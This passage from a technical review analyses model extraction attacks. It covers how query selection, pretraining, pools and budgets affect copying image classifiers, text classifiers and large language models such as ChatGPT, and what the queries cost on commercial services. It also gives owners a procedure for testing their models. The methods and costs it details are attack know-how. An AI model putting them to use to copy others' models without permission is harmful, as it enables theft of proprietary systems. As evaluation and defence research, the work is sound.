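To find out why queries unrelated to the task help, the researchers altered the targets to return a false but consistent answer whenever the original model's confidence was below a threshold. Copies of these targets performed about as well as copies trained on in-distribution data alone, or worse. The effect was weaker for Wikipedia sentences and strings of random words, which resemble the MNLI data more closely. The experiment shows that unrelated queries help only to the extent that the target's answers to them reflect how it handles its real task. It doesn't show that such queries are useless against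 an ordinary target, which doesn't alter its answers this way.

Shafran and colleagues argue that a copier without any in-distribution data has almost no chance of finding relevant inputs, but the number they give is poor evidence for this. They estimate that only 0.00001% of random images are in-distribution for the CIFAR-10 model, counting an image as in-distribution if the model gives a confident answer. The estimate assumes a setting that makes the model less confident. With the standard setting, the figure is 59%.

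Shafran and colleagues conclude that in-distribution data "dominates other factors", including the rule for choosing queries. Their experiments give better support for the importance of in-distribution data than for the claim that it matters more than the selection rule. The main comparisons vary the source of the queries and, apart from one attack that generates its own images, don't test different ways of choosing among the same inputs. For that, they cite the active learning literature, where the reported improvements from advanced methods are up to 7% when labelling 5% of CIFAR-10 and up to 5% when labelling 10%. These gains are much smaller than the differences they found between data sources, but someone copying a model might still want them.

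They compared the cost of querying a model with the cost of buying labels. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images through commercial services would cost $2,000 to $2,400. At the higher price, a 20-million-query attack is cheaper than buying the labels only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that such an attack would cost $100,000, which is about 40 times that price per query. A copier with 3,000 in-distribution images could pay up to $0.80 per query before spending as much as the labels cost.

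The calculation assumes that collecting the images is free, which is reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks but wrong for medical scans. It also leaves out the cost of designing and training the target.

### How much each factor contributes

Oliynyk and colleagues come closer to separating the factors in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They ran 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 targets, varying the substitute model, the pool, the query budget and the selection method.

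The table below shows agreement in per cent for one target, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. By default, the copier sends random queries from a pool of generated images and trains a pretrained ResNet-18. Each row changes one part of this setup.

| What changes | 1,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random → adaptive selection | 66.32 → 68.24 | 76.19 → 78.79 |
| Generated images → similar photographs (CINIC-10) | 66.32 → 71.49 | 76.19 → 87.52 |
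| Generated images → the target's training images | 66.32 → 82.50 | 76.19 → 92.40 |
| Small network from scratch → pretrained ResNet-18 | 24.58 → 66.32 | 54.81 → 76.19 |

Adaptive selection adds the least at both budgets. The last row combines the effects of a different architecture and of pretraining, so we can't tell how much each contributes, but a copier can make both changes without extra queries.

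The selection method in the table was also the best of the three that Oliynyk and colleagues tried, but it did worse than random selection in 3 of 12 comparisons. The second method queries images altered to cross the substitute's decision boundary, so that the target's answers can correct the boundary there. It did worse than random selection in 9 of 15 comparisons, and a combination of the two methods did worse in 6 of 15.

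Giving the substitute the same architecture as the target matters less than other papers have suggested. With 1,000 of the target's own training images, a ResNet-18 substitute agreed with the ResNet-34 target more often than a ResNet-34 substitute did (82.50% against 78.74%). With 45,000 images, the two substitutes agreed with the target almost equally often.

Papers have overlooked the effect of the target's own accuracy. Copies trained on 45,000 of the original images reproduced 95% to 98% of the target's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. Agreement therefore tends to level off near the target's accuracy, and once the copies reach that level, all selection rules look equally good in a test.

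### Where adaptive selection should help most

Advocates of adaptive selection can reply that these averages hide the cases where the order of queries should matter most, such as when the query budget is small, the pool suits the task badly, or the substitute isn't pretrained.

In the experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, the gains from adaptive choice were unreliable below 10,000 queries, even though the substitute was pretrained. This weakens the argument that adaptive choice helps most with small query budgets, where each wasted query matters more. The active learning results cited by Shafran and colleagues support that argument, with larger gains at 5% of the dataset than at 10%. But in active learning, the pool usually contains only images that belong to the task, so a poor ranking does less harm.

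The case for adaptive selection is stronger when few of the pool's inputs are relevant. If only 2% are, 10,000 random queries include about 200 useful ones, while a rule that picks relevant inputs half the time selects 5,000. This difference probably explains the gains that Knockoff Nets reported with its combined pool. However, a rule based on the substitute's uncertainty may not pick out the relevant inputs.

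A pool can also be unsuitable because it is too easy. After 1,000 random queries from the generated images, the copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch agreed with it on 91% of held-out generated images but only 66% of real ones. After 45,000 queries, the figures were 93% and 77%. The copy evidently had little left to learn from most of the generated images, which would explain why picking the harder ones helped.

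Pretraining may reduce the benefit of adaptive selection. Marich's lead over random selection shrank from 15 points to about 1 when the substitute was a pretrained network, but that test also changed the architecture. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a pretrained ResNet-18 still gained 3 to 5 points from adaptive selection at 10,000 queries, so pretraining doesn't always remove the benefit. Isolating the effect of pretraining would require training the same architecture with and without pretrained weights, using both random and adaptive queries from the same pool.

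Published papers often omit the details needed for even a rough answer. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues found that 29 of 47 papers on image classifiers don't report whether the substitute started from pretrained weights, and 40 don't report whether the target did.

There is even less evidence for text. Of the 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour that Oliynyk and colleagues collected, almost half are about image classifiers, and the rest cover many kinds of model. The main comparisons of adaptive and random selection on text classifiers come from Pal and colleagues and from Karmakar and Basu, and both groups were testing their own attacks. An independent test on a pretrained text model, with the same query pool and budget for both methods, would be more useful than another selection rule.

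### A procedure for a fair test

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing every attack that optimises its queries with the same attack without the optimisation. The procedure below follows their advice and adds some controls they don't list, such as repeated runs.

1. **Describe the copier.** State whether the target returns labels or probabilities, what the pool contains, and which models are pretrained and on what data. Check the pool for images or texts that also appear in the target's training or test data.
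2. **Set one budget for everything.** It should cover the first batch, every later batch, and any inputs that the copier sends for validation or tuning.
3. **Run the adaptive method and a random baseline side by side.** Use the same pool, substitute architecture, starting weights, first batch and training schedule. If the adaptive method trains five substitutes and lets them vote, the baseline should do the same.
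4. **Tune both methods equally.** A tuned rule will often beat an untuned baseline even if the rule itself adds nothing.
5. **Repeat the comparison.** Draw a new first batch and new random starting values each time, and use them for both methods. Report the difference in each run, the average and the spread.
6. **Measure accuracy and agreement on a fixed test set.** It should contain the kind of inputs that the target handles in practice. Give the target's own accuracy too, since a copy's accuracy means little without it.
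7. **Test several budgets.** Include some that are small enough for the copies to be well below the target's accuracy.

Repeated runs matter because the gains are so small. Suppose adaptive selection's gains over the baseline in five paired runs are 3.1, −0.4, 2.2, 4.0 and 0.6 points. The average gain is 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The standard error is therefore 1.8/√5 = 0.8, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 4.1, so the true gain could be zero. Ten runs with the same average and spread would narrow the margin from 2.2 points to 1.3, and the interval would then exclude zero.

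Another useful measure is the number of random queries needed to match the adaptive result. For SimpleNet, the smallest of the three targets, Oliynyk and colleagues got 76.14% agreement with 10,000 chosen queries and 76.42% with 20,000 random ones. At 10,000 queries, adaptive choice raised agreement by only 3.3 points over random choice, but doubling the number of random queries raised it only slightly more.

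The choice of test set can also change the conclusion. A copier who has only generated images would see the 91% agreement mentioned above and think the copy was nearly finished. The CINIC-10 photographs are harder than the target's usual inputs, so testing on them makes the copy look worse than it is. After 20,000 queries, a copy of the same target agreed with it on 75.89% of held-out CINIC-10 images but on 87.52% of real test images. An owner who has the target's own test data should use it.

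If the concern is adversarial examples, the test should also measure how many examples made with the copy fool the target, and report how much they alter the input. In 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the maximum alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, so the papers' success rates aren't comparable.

### Queries that the reported budget leaves out

Queries used for hyperparameter search are the easiest to miss when counting. Suppose a copier tries ten settings for an adaptive attack, uses 1,000 queries on each, and reports the best result as a "1,000-query" attack. If the trials don't reuse each other's answers, the attack took 10,000 queries.

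Tuning an attack's settings usually takes fewer queries with random selection than with adaptive selection. The copier can send 1,000 random inputs, save the answers and train a substitute on them with each of ten settings, without sending any more queries. An adaptive attack can't reuse its answers as easily, because each setting produces a different substitute, and the attack uses that substitute to select its next inputs. If ten adaptive trials of 1,000 queries each share only their first 100, they take 100 + 10 × 900 = 9,100 queries in total.

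The tuned attack should therefore be compared with a random baseline that uses about 9,000 or 10,000 queries, which can reverse the result. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 1,000 adaptive queries gave 68.24% agreement and 1,000 random ones gave 66.32%, but 10,000 random queries gave 73.40%. A copier who needed ten trials, each with 1,000 new queries, to find good settings would have reached higher agreement by sending 10,000 random queries instead.

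Validation can use queries too, so Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting any target-labelled validation set towards the query budget, as Jindal and colleagues did. But the budgets Oliynyk and colleagues state for their own experiments leave out the 5,000 validation images they used to choose hyperparameters. If a copier chose hyperparameters by agreement with the target, the target would have to label all 5,000 images, and a budget of 1,000 queries would become 6,000. Choosing by accuracy avoids those queries, but only if the copier already knows the correct labels.

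Reported prices have the same gap. Oliynyk and colleagues note that papers on attacks against commercial services report the price of the queries but not the cost of training the substitute or finding a suitable architecture and settings.

An owner can avoid repeated queries during the test by having the target label the entire pool once and saving the answers. Each simulated attack then looks up the saved answers for the inputs it selects. The owner should still count every distinct input a real copier would have had to send, including those in failed trials.

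## Query budgets for text and image classifiers compared

Some attacks on text classifiers work with a few hundred queries, while some on image classifiers use 20 million. Most of this gap comes from what the copier starts with, not from how hard the models are to copy. Someone copying a text classifier can usually download a strong language model and a pool of real sentences for free, while the image attacks that use the most queries start without a pretrained model or real images.

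Pal and colleagues used the same method on text and image models, and the text models were not clearly easier to copy. With 10,000 queries chosen by k-center, their copies agreed with the three text targets 76% to 78% of the time, and with the three image targets 64%, 71% and 96% of the time.

### What moves the budget

Words can't be changed in tiny steps the way pixels can, so people copying a text classifier mostly pick real sentences from a pool, and these are useful from the first query. Someone copying an image classifier with images generated from noise needs many more queries.

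Selection rules that use only the substitute's class probabilities, such as entropy and k-center, work on text without changes. Rules that compare the inputs themselves need a new measure of distance. "The film is good" and "The film is bad" differ by one word, while "I loved this movie" shares no words with either. The solution is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts. A common measure for two embeddings u and v is the cosine distance,

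1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which depends on their directions and not their lengths. The distance between (3, 1) and (6, 2) is 0, and between (3, 1) and (1, 3) it is 0.4. Marich's mismatch filter, which compares raw inputs, would need this change for text. The choice of embedding matters too. If it mainly reflects the topic, the good and bad reviews end up side by side, although a sentiment classifier has to separate them.

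Starting from a pretrained substitute probably saves more text queries than any selection rule. Pal and colleagues trained their substitutes from scratch and needed 20,000 random Wikipedia passages to reach 82.8% agreement with a classifier of news topics (AG News). Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, started from a pretrained BERT and reached 82.3% on the same task with 960 random Wikipedia sentences. Both had label-only access. The two targets were different networks, so the twentyfold difference is only a rough estimate of the queries saved by pretraining. Pretraining also helps with images, but public image models may help little with a specialised subject such as medical scans.

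More classes usually require more queries, because the substitute needs examples of each. Most of the text targets in these studies have two to four classes, while some image targets have 200 or more. The balance between classes also affects how many queries are needed. When Dai and colleagues sent random Wikipedia sentences to a hate speech detector, it returned one answer up to 30 times as often as the other. At that ratio, 191 random queries include about six examples of the rarer class.

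The similarity between the pool and the target's data matters for both media. Dai and colleagues tested this on a classifier of film reviews (IMDB) by drawing random queries from three sources. The table shows agreement in per cent:

| Source of the random queries | 120 queries | 320 queries | 800 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 53.4 | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| Another set of film reviews (SST-2) | 70.8 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
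| The target's own training data | 75.5 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Even 120 reviews from the other set gave a better copy than 800 Wikipedia sentences.

### MeaeQ: a few hundred sentences chosen in advance

MeaeQ tries to find task-related text within a general pool. It works like this:

1. **Describe the task in a sentence.** For a film-review classifier, Dai and colleagues used "This is a movie review."
2. **Filter for relevance.** A public language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares this description with every sentence in the pool. MeaeQ keeps a sentence if the model gives at least a 0.95 probability that the description follows from it.
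3. **Cluster the rest.** MeaeQ computes an embedding of each remaining sentence and groups the embeddings into as many clusters as the copier has queries.
4. **Send one sentence per cluster.** It picks the one closest to the cluster's centre, sends all the picks to the target and trains the substitute on the answers.

The filter needs only a rough description of what the service does. For the hate speech detector, it selected encyclopedia sentences about antisemitism and racism. These are closer to hate speech than a random sentence about a hit song is, though they aren't hate speech.

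The clustering spreads the chosen sentences across the range of candidates. This is more sensible than maximizing the total distance between them, which Dai and colleagues say the clustering approximates. Suppose six candidates lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10, and the copier can send four. Clustering picks 4, 6 and one candidate from each end. The largest total distance comes from 0, 1, 9 and 10, which leaves out the middle and includes two near-duplicates at each end.

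The targets were BERT models that detected hate speech or classified film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) or news stories (AG News), and they returned only labels. The substitute was also a pretrained BERT, and the query pool was a large set of Wikipedia articles. The table shows average percentage agreement over ten runs. "In rounds" means that the copier sent several batches of queries and retrained the substitute between them.

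| Target | Queries | Random | Random, in rounds | Entropy, in rounds | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| | 382 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| | 574 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| | 335 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| | 536 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| | 200 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
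| | 320 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| | 600 | 74.0 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| | 960 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

MeaeQ came first in all 12 comparisons. Its average lead over entropy selection fell from 11 points at the smallest budgets to under 4 at the largest. On the two film-review targets, it matched or beat the other methods' best results with 40% as many queries. The lead was smallest on AG News, where the filter helps less because many Wikipedia articles already resemble news.

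The copies of the hate speech detector trained on 191 random queries were useless. Their accuracy was exactly 50.0% in all ten runs, so they evidently gave the same answer to every input. Always giving the opposite answer would have matched the detector on 54.8% of inputs.

MeaeQ isn't adaptive, because it chooses every query before sending the first one. This avoids the cold start, and the copier trains the substitute only once. But MeaeQ can't adjust its queries if the answers show that its criterion for relevance was wrong. With MeaeQ, an owner can still run a demanding test of a text classifier on a very small query budget, without an adaptive algorithm.

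Entropy selection searched the whole Wikipedia pool, while MeaeQ chose only from sentences that had passed its filter, so these results don't show that adaptive selection is useless for text. Entropy selection within the filtered pool wasn't tested. Clustering matters less as the budget grows, and if the budget equals the number of filtered sentences, every sentence becomes its own cluster. An adaptive rule might therefore help most at budgets of a few thousand queries, once a filter has removed the irrelevant text.

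The table also includes a fairly clean test of adaptive selection on a pretrained text model, run by researchers who weren't promoting the method. The right baseline for entropy selection is random selection in rounds, because sending queries in rounds changed the results by up to 8 points even when every query was random. Against that baseline, entropy selection did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, by 5.9 points on average. Most of this gain came from the hate speech detector, where searching for uncertain inputs probably turned up examples of the rare class. On the other three targets, the average gain was 1.4 points.

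The query budgets may not count all the data a copier needs. Dai and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best version of each model, and the validation sets they list contain 192 to 24,000 texts from the targets' own data. If they also used these sets to choose the copies, a real copier would have needed either correct labels for similar texts or more queries.

They also copied a version of ChatGPT from early 2023 that they had instructed to detect hate speech. With about 1,531 sentences, the best of ten runs produced a copy that agreed with ChatGPT 85.4% of the time when MeaeQ chose the sentences, 76.6% when entropy was used and 59.8% when they were chosen at random. A copier could identify the best run only by testing all ten copies against more of ChatGPT's answers.

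### Commercial services in 2023

Most published budgets come from targets that the researchers trained themselves. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, instead copied commercial services that recognise emotions in faces or the sentiment of a text. In the main experiments, the copier sent random inputs from 80% of a dataset, received probabilities, and measured agreement on the other 20%. The face datasets contained posed expressions (KDEF), photographs from the internet (RAFDB), faces at social events (EXPW) and small black-and-white images (FER+). Agreement in per cent was as follows:

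| Service | KDEF, about 3,000 queries | RAFDB, about 12,000 | EXPW, about 27,000 | FER+, about 3,000 | IMDB (text) | Yelp (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.8 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| Microsoft | – | 85.0 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 86.4 | 92.2 |
| Face++ | 73.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 | – | – |

The paper gives no query counts for text, so these results don't show that text takes fewer queries. The text services also had only three or four classes, compared with seven or eight for faces.

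For faces, the first few hundred queries produced most of the agreement. On Microsoft's service, 256 random RAFDB photographs gave 68.9% agreement, 1,024 gave 77.4% and 4,096 gave 81.4%. Sending all of the roughly 12,000 photographs added only another three points.

Liang and colleagues tested more advanced query strategies on faces only. K-center selection did worse than random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, at budgets from about 1,000 to 8,200 queries, and scored 0.5 points lower on average. They attribute this to the cold start, since the substitute had used up most of the budget by the time it learned to represent faces. The same method beat random selection by 3 to 10 points on a CIFAR-10 target they had trained themselves, so a fault in their code probably doesn't explain the poor results on faces. A gain on a standard test model may therefore not carry over to a commercial one.

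Semi-supervised learning worked better. With this method, the substitute also trains on images the copier never sent, using its own predictions as labels. This raised agreement by an average of about 1 point on Microsoft's service and 6 on Amazon's, without extra queries.

Sending images altered to confuse the substitute model raised agreement with Amazon's service on FER+ by 3 to 6 points on average, depending on how the copier altered them, but lowered agreement with Face++ on the same dataset by 17 to 45 points. The Face++ baseline looks unreliable, though, because it reached 72.6% agreement with 1,024 queries and only 64.3% with the full set.

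How the copier trained the substitute mattered far more for text than for faces. Pretraining raised agreement on IMDB by 12 to 48 points, depending on the service and the language model, but helped only marginally with faces. The text gains probably overstate the benefit of pretraining, because large language models learn poorly from scratch and a copier without a pretrained one would choose a simpler network. For one language model copying Amazon's service, agreement ranged from 42.9% to 81.2% depending on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the substitute's weights during training. An owner who trains a text substitute badly could wrongly conclude that the target is safe.

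Copies also did worse on inputs unlike the queries used to make them. The copy of Amazon's face service made with pictures of posed expressions agreed with the service on 77.8% of such pictures but only 33.6% of the RAFDB photographs. A copy of Amazon's text service made with Yelp reviews scored 90.9% on Yelp and 68.1% on IMDB.

All these figures are at least three years old, and some describe services that no longer exist. Microsoft had already withdrawn its emotion recognition. The Microsoft results in the table appear to come from answers that other researchers had recorded between 2020 and 2022. Those answers included only the top class and its probability, so Liang and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

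Services that remain available also change. Amazon's sentiment service changed its answer on about 17% of the IMDB reviews between 2020 and 2021, and on less than 1% the following year. Between 2020 and 2021, agreement with Microsoft's face service on FER+ rose by almost 6 points, apparently because Microsoft had updated the model. An owner should therefore repeat the measurement after every major update.

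### Published budgets side by side

The table below gives one setup from each study. Where a study covers both media, the row lists both.

| Study | Medium and target | Access | Query source | Substitute | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Text: film reviews (SST-2) | Labels | Wikipedia, filtered and clustered | Pretrained BERT | 536 | 86.5% agreement |
| Karmakar and Basu | Text: BBC news topics | Labels | Other news stories, Marich | Pretrained BERT | 474 | 85.5% accuracy |
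| Krishna and colleagues | Text: film reviews (SST2) | Probabilities | Wikipedia, random | Pretrained BERT-large | 67,349 | 94.9% agreement |
| Pal and colleagues | Text: AG News; images: CIFAR-10 | Labels | Wikipedia; ImageNet (k-center for both) | From scratch | 20,000 each | 84.2%; 73.0% agreement |
| Liang and colleagues | Images: Amazon's face service | Probabilities | Similar photographs, random | ResNet-50 from scratch | About 12,000 | 63.5% agreement |
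| Oliynyk and colleagues | Images: CIFAR-10 | Labels | Generated images, adaptive | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 78.6% agreement |
| Jindal and colleagues | Images: CIFAR-10 | Labels | ImageNet, consensus entropy | Five pretrained networks | 30,000 | 83.0% agreement |
| Orekondy and colleagues | Images: bird species | Probabilities | ImageNet, reward-driven | Pretrained ResNet-34 | 60,000 | 69.7% accuracy |
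| Rosenthal and colleagues | Images: CIFAR-10 | Labels | Generator trained during the attack | Two networks from scratch | 8 million | 87.9% accuracy |
| Truong and colleagues | Images: CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | Generator trained during the attack | One network from scratch | 20 million | 88.1% accuracy |

These rows can't be ranked by score, because a higher score may only mean an easier target. Guessing gives about 50% agreement on film reviews, which have two classes, and 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Dai and colleagues reached 86.5% on film reviews, which is 73% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.6% on CIFAR-10, which is 76% of that distance. Correcting for guessing therefore reverses the order, but it doesn't account for how hard the reviews or images are to classify.

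Rows with the same dataset aren't directly comparable either. The CIFAR-10 targets are different networks with different accuracy, some rows report agreement and others accuracy, and the budgets differ in how they account for validation and tuning. Showing that one method needs fewer queries than another requires testing both on the same target.

Which method copies best can depend on the query budget. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports 81.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 label-only queries, using pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With the same number of queries, DisGUIDE, the method of Rosenthal and colleagues, reached 12.57%, barely better than guessing. DisGUIDE starts with an untrained generator and needs far more queries to become useful. The test shows that a ready-made generator helps greatly at small budgets,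 but it is little evidence of which method copies better when queries are plentiful.

### What the queries cost

Text services usually charge by length and image services by the picture. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Comprehend* price list gave the price of sentiment analysis as $0.0001 per 100-character unit, with a minimum of 300 characters per request. A 550-character comment counts as six units, so analysing 10,000 of them uses 60,000 units and costs $6.00. Customers get 50,000 free units a month in their first year, which would lower the bill to $1.00.

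AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists a price of $0.001 per image for the first million images each month. A sentence under 300 characters costs less than a third as much, but a typical IMDB review of 234 words, or roughly 1,400 characters, costs more than an image, at about $0.0014. A rule that favours long passages can therefore cost more than random selection with the same number of queries. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* instead bills sentiment analysis in units of 1,000 characters, so a short sentence costs as much there as a 1,000-character passage.

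For human labels, AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists $0.012 as the lowest payment to a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, for classifying one text or image. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* page recommends several reviewers per item to improve accuracy. The table compares the two sources of labels, leaving out free allowances and the fees AWS adds to workers' pay:

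| Items | Answers from the service | One worker per item | Three workers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 536 sentences of up to 300 characters | $0.16 | $6.43 | $19.30 |
| 10,000 comments of 550 characters | $6.00 | $120 | $360 |
| 12,000 pictures | $12 | $144 | $432 |

The worker prices are a historical benchmark. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. SentiSense's *Amazon is shutting Mechanical Turk on September 30 after 21 years* (2026) reported that the marketplace would shut down entirely two months later.

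Labeling the 10,000 comments with the service is 20 times cheaper than paying one worker per comment and 60 times cheaper than paying three. Even trying ten settings with new queries each time would cost the copier only $60. At these prices, query costs won't stop anyone from copying a text classifier. Workers also can't replace the target if the copier wants a model that agrees with it, because they don't reproduce its mistakes.

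Buying labels is still cheaper than running a data-free attack on an image model, as Shafran and colleagues found. Amazon charges less per picture at higher volumes, so 20 million queries in one month would cost $13,200. That is about an eighth of Rosenthal and colleagues' estimate, but still more than five times the price of labelling all of CIFAR-10.

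## Query choice and budgets when the target generates text

The text models described so far return one of a few classes. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude instead write a passage, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A copier learns more from each query to such a model, but scoring candidate queries and judging the quality of the copy are harder.

### What changes when the answer is a passage

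A label from a two-class target carries at most one bit of information, and a label from a ten-class target at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A token from a target with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry up to 16.6 bits. The actual amount is much lower because most words are easy to predict from the ones before them, but a long answer still gives the copier far more information than a label does.

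Training uses the whole answer. For a query x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, the copier adjusts the substitute to reduce

−Σ ln P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

so an answer of 200 tokens gives the substitute 200 examples of which token comes next. With text-only access, the copier sees the token that the target picked at each step but not the probabilities of the others. This is the equivalent of label-only access.

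Class entropy cannot score queries when the target generates text, because there are no classes and there are far too many possible answers to sum over. Entropy over whole answers would also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a substitute always names the correct capital of Australia but is equally likely to phrase the answer in ten ways, the entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If it is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer to another question, with one phrasing for each, the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Entropy selection would send the question about Australia, from which the substitute has nothing to learn.

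A common replacement is the perplexity of the substitute's own answer, exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ is the probability it gave to the j-th of N tokens. Perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if every token had 0.9. It is sensitive to wording, and it is low when the substitute assigns high probability to a wrong answer. The substitute also has to generate a whole answer to every candidate query before the copier can rank the candidates.

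Solving the same tasks as the target is also different from writing the same text. Suppose the target answers a sum with "3 times 4 is 12, so the answer is 12." One copy writes "12", and another writes "3 times 4 is 14, so the answer is 14." The second copy's text is much closer to the target's, but only the first copy is correct. Studies therefore report task accuracy alongside a measure of text similarity, such as BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. Neither measures agreement as defined for classifiers, which also counts whether the copy reproduces the target's mistakes.

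### Six methods on the same target

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six extraction methods under text-only access. They also tested ten defences, whose effects varied with the attack. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a public model with 70 billion parameters, and every substitute started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The pool held 100,000 prompts in random order. Four-fifths were requests from real chatbot users, and the rest were questions from public datasets.

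Four of the methods simply take prompts from the start of this pool, so their queries are random. They differ in how they train the substitute:

- SeqKD trains it on the target's answers as they are.
- SODA trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
- GAD trains a second network to tell the two models' answers apart, and trains the substitute to fool that network.
- LoRD has it compare pairs of its own answers, as explained below.

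The other two methods change the queries. Model Leeching puts questions from the pool into a template and trains only on the final answer it extracts from each response. QEDKS builds its own queries. With a budget of 1,000, it used 3 starting questions, 498 questions made from templates and 499 follow-ups to the target's earlier answers. QEDKS is the only adaptive method of the six, but Liu and colleagues ran it without one of its adaptive parts, the ranking by perplexity.

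The table shows the results with 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average over six tests of science, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. Similarity is the BERTScore between the copy's and the target's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts, rescaled so that unrelated texts score about 0. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

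| Method | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Similarity | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Fixed pool | 61.1 | 0.338 | 12.2 |
| SeqKD | Fixed pool | 61.1 | 0.337 | 12.4 |
| LoRD | Fixed pool | 57.4 | 0.289 | 18.8 |
| GAD | Fixed pool | 55.8 | 0.148 | 56.3 |
| Model Leeching | Fixed pool, in templates | 61.1 | 0.073 | 5.5 |
| QEDKS | Templates and follow-ups | 59.1 | 0.349 | 11.9 |

Plain training on random prompts was as accurate as any other method. QEDKS came first on similarity, but only by 0.011. Model Leeching's copy solved as many tasks as the best of the others but wrote almost nothing like the target, so a copy can score high on accuracy and low on similarity. Results also varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. GAD's copy had the highest score in mathematics (86.1%) and the lowest in general knowledge (35.1%, against 63.4% for Model Leeching).

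The four fixed-pool methods trained on the same queries, so the gap of more than 5 points between the best and worst of them comes from training. That gap is as wide as the one across the whole table. SeqKD and QEDKS use different queries, and both train on the target's complete answers. The two-point difference in accuracy between them could come from either the queries or the training, because QEDKS used a learning rate ten times higher and went through its data twice instead of once.

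It could also be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues list another SeqKD copy made with the same two models and the same budget. Its accuracy is 58.3%, which is 2.8 points lower than that of the SeqKD copy in the table, but its similarity to the target is 0.374, higher than that of any copy in the table. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

### What the copy gained, and what more queries did

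The 8B model could already answer questions before the copying began, so judging the attacks requires its scores on the same tests without any extra training. Liu and colleagues don't report those scores.

The results at smaller and larger budgets allow a rough estimate:

| Method | Accuracy (%) at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries | Similarity | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7, 61.1, 60.5 | 0.343, 0.337, 0.139 | 12.1, 12.4, 46.4 |
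| SODA | 60.9, 61.1, 61.4 | 0.344, 0.338, 0.159 | 12.2, 12.2, 40.6 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7, 61.1, 56.3 | 0.337, 0.073, −0.009 | 12.2, 5.5, 4.8 |
| QEDKS | 59.9, 59.1, 57.7 | 0.350, 0.349, 0.350 | 12.3, 11.9, 12.3 |

SeqKD goes through the answers once and updates the weights after every 32. If these settings also applied at 100 queries, the substitute received only three or four small updates, so its scores should be close to those it had before training on the answers. With those scores as the baseline, sending 1,000 queries raised accuracy by about 0.4 points and didn't raise similarity. The benchmark may therefore measure which methods damage a good substitute more than which methods copy best.

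Larger budgets sometimes made the copies worse. Between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, similarity fell by more than half for SeqKD and SODA, and repetition rose above 40%, which suggests that many of their answers repeated in loops. Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause, but a fault in training seems more likely than harm from the extra answers. The decline in Model Leeching's similarity is easier to explain, because it trains the copy on bare answers and more queries teach the copy to write that way. An owner who sees a copy get worse as the budget grows should read some of its output before concluding that extra queries don't help.

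The methods ranked differently in the same paper's tests of defences, which used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, as the substitute. With 1,000 queries and unaltered answers, QEDKS reached 63.3% accuracy and SeqKD 57.6%. On 508 multiple-choice questions, the QEDKS copy's answers matched the target's 46.7% of the time. The SeqKD and SODA copies matched about 25% of the time, slightly less often than the original Qwen2.5-7B (27.8%). QEDKS may have done better because this substitute had more to learn, or because QEDKS trains the substitute more intensively. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from the same family, gave the target's answer 70.5% of the time without any copying, far more often than any of the copies.

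### LoRD: more training from each answer

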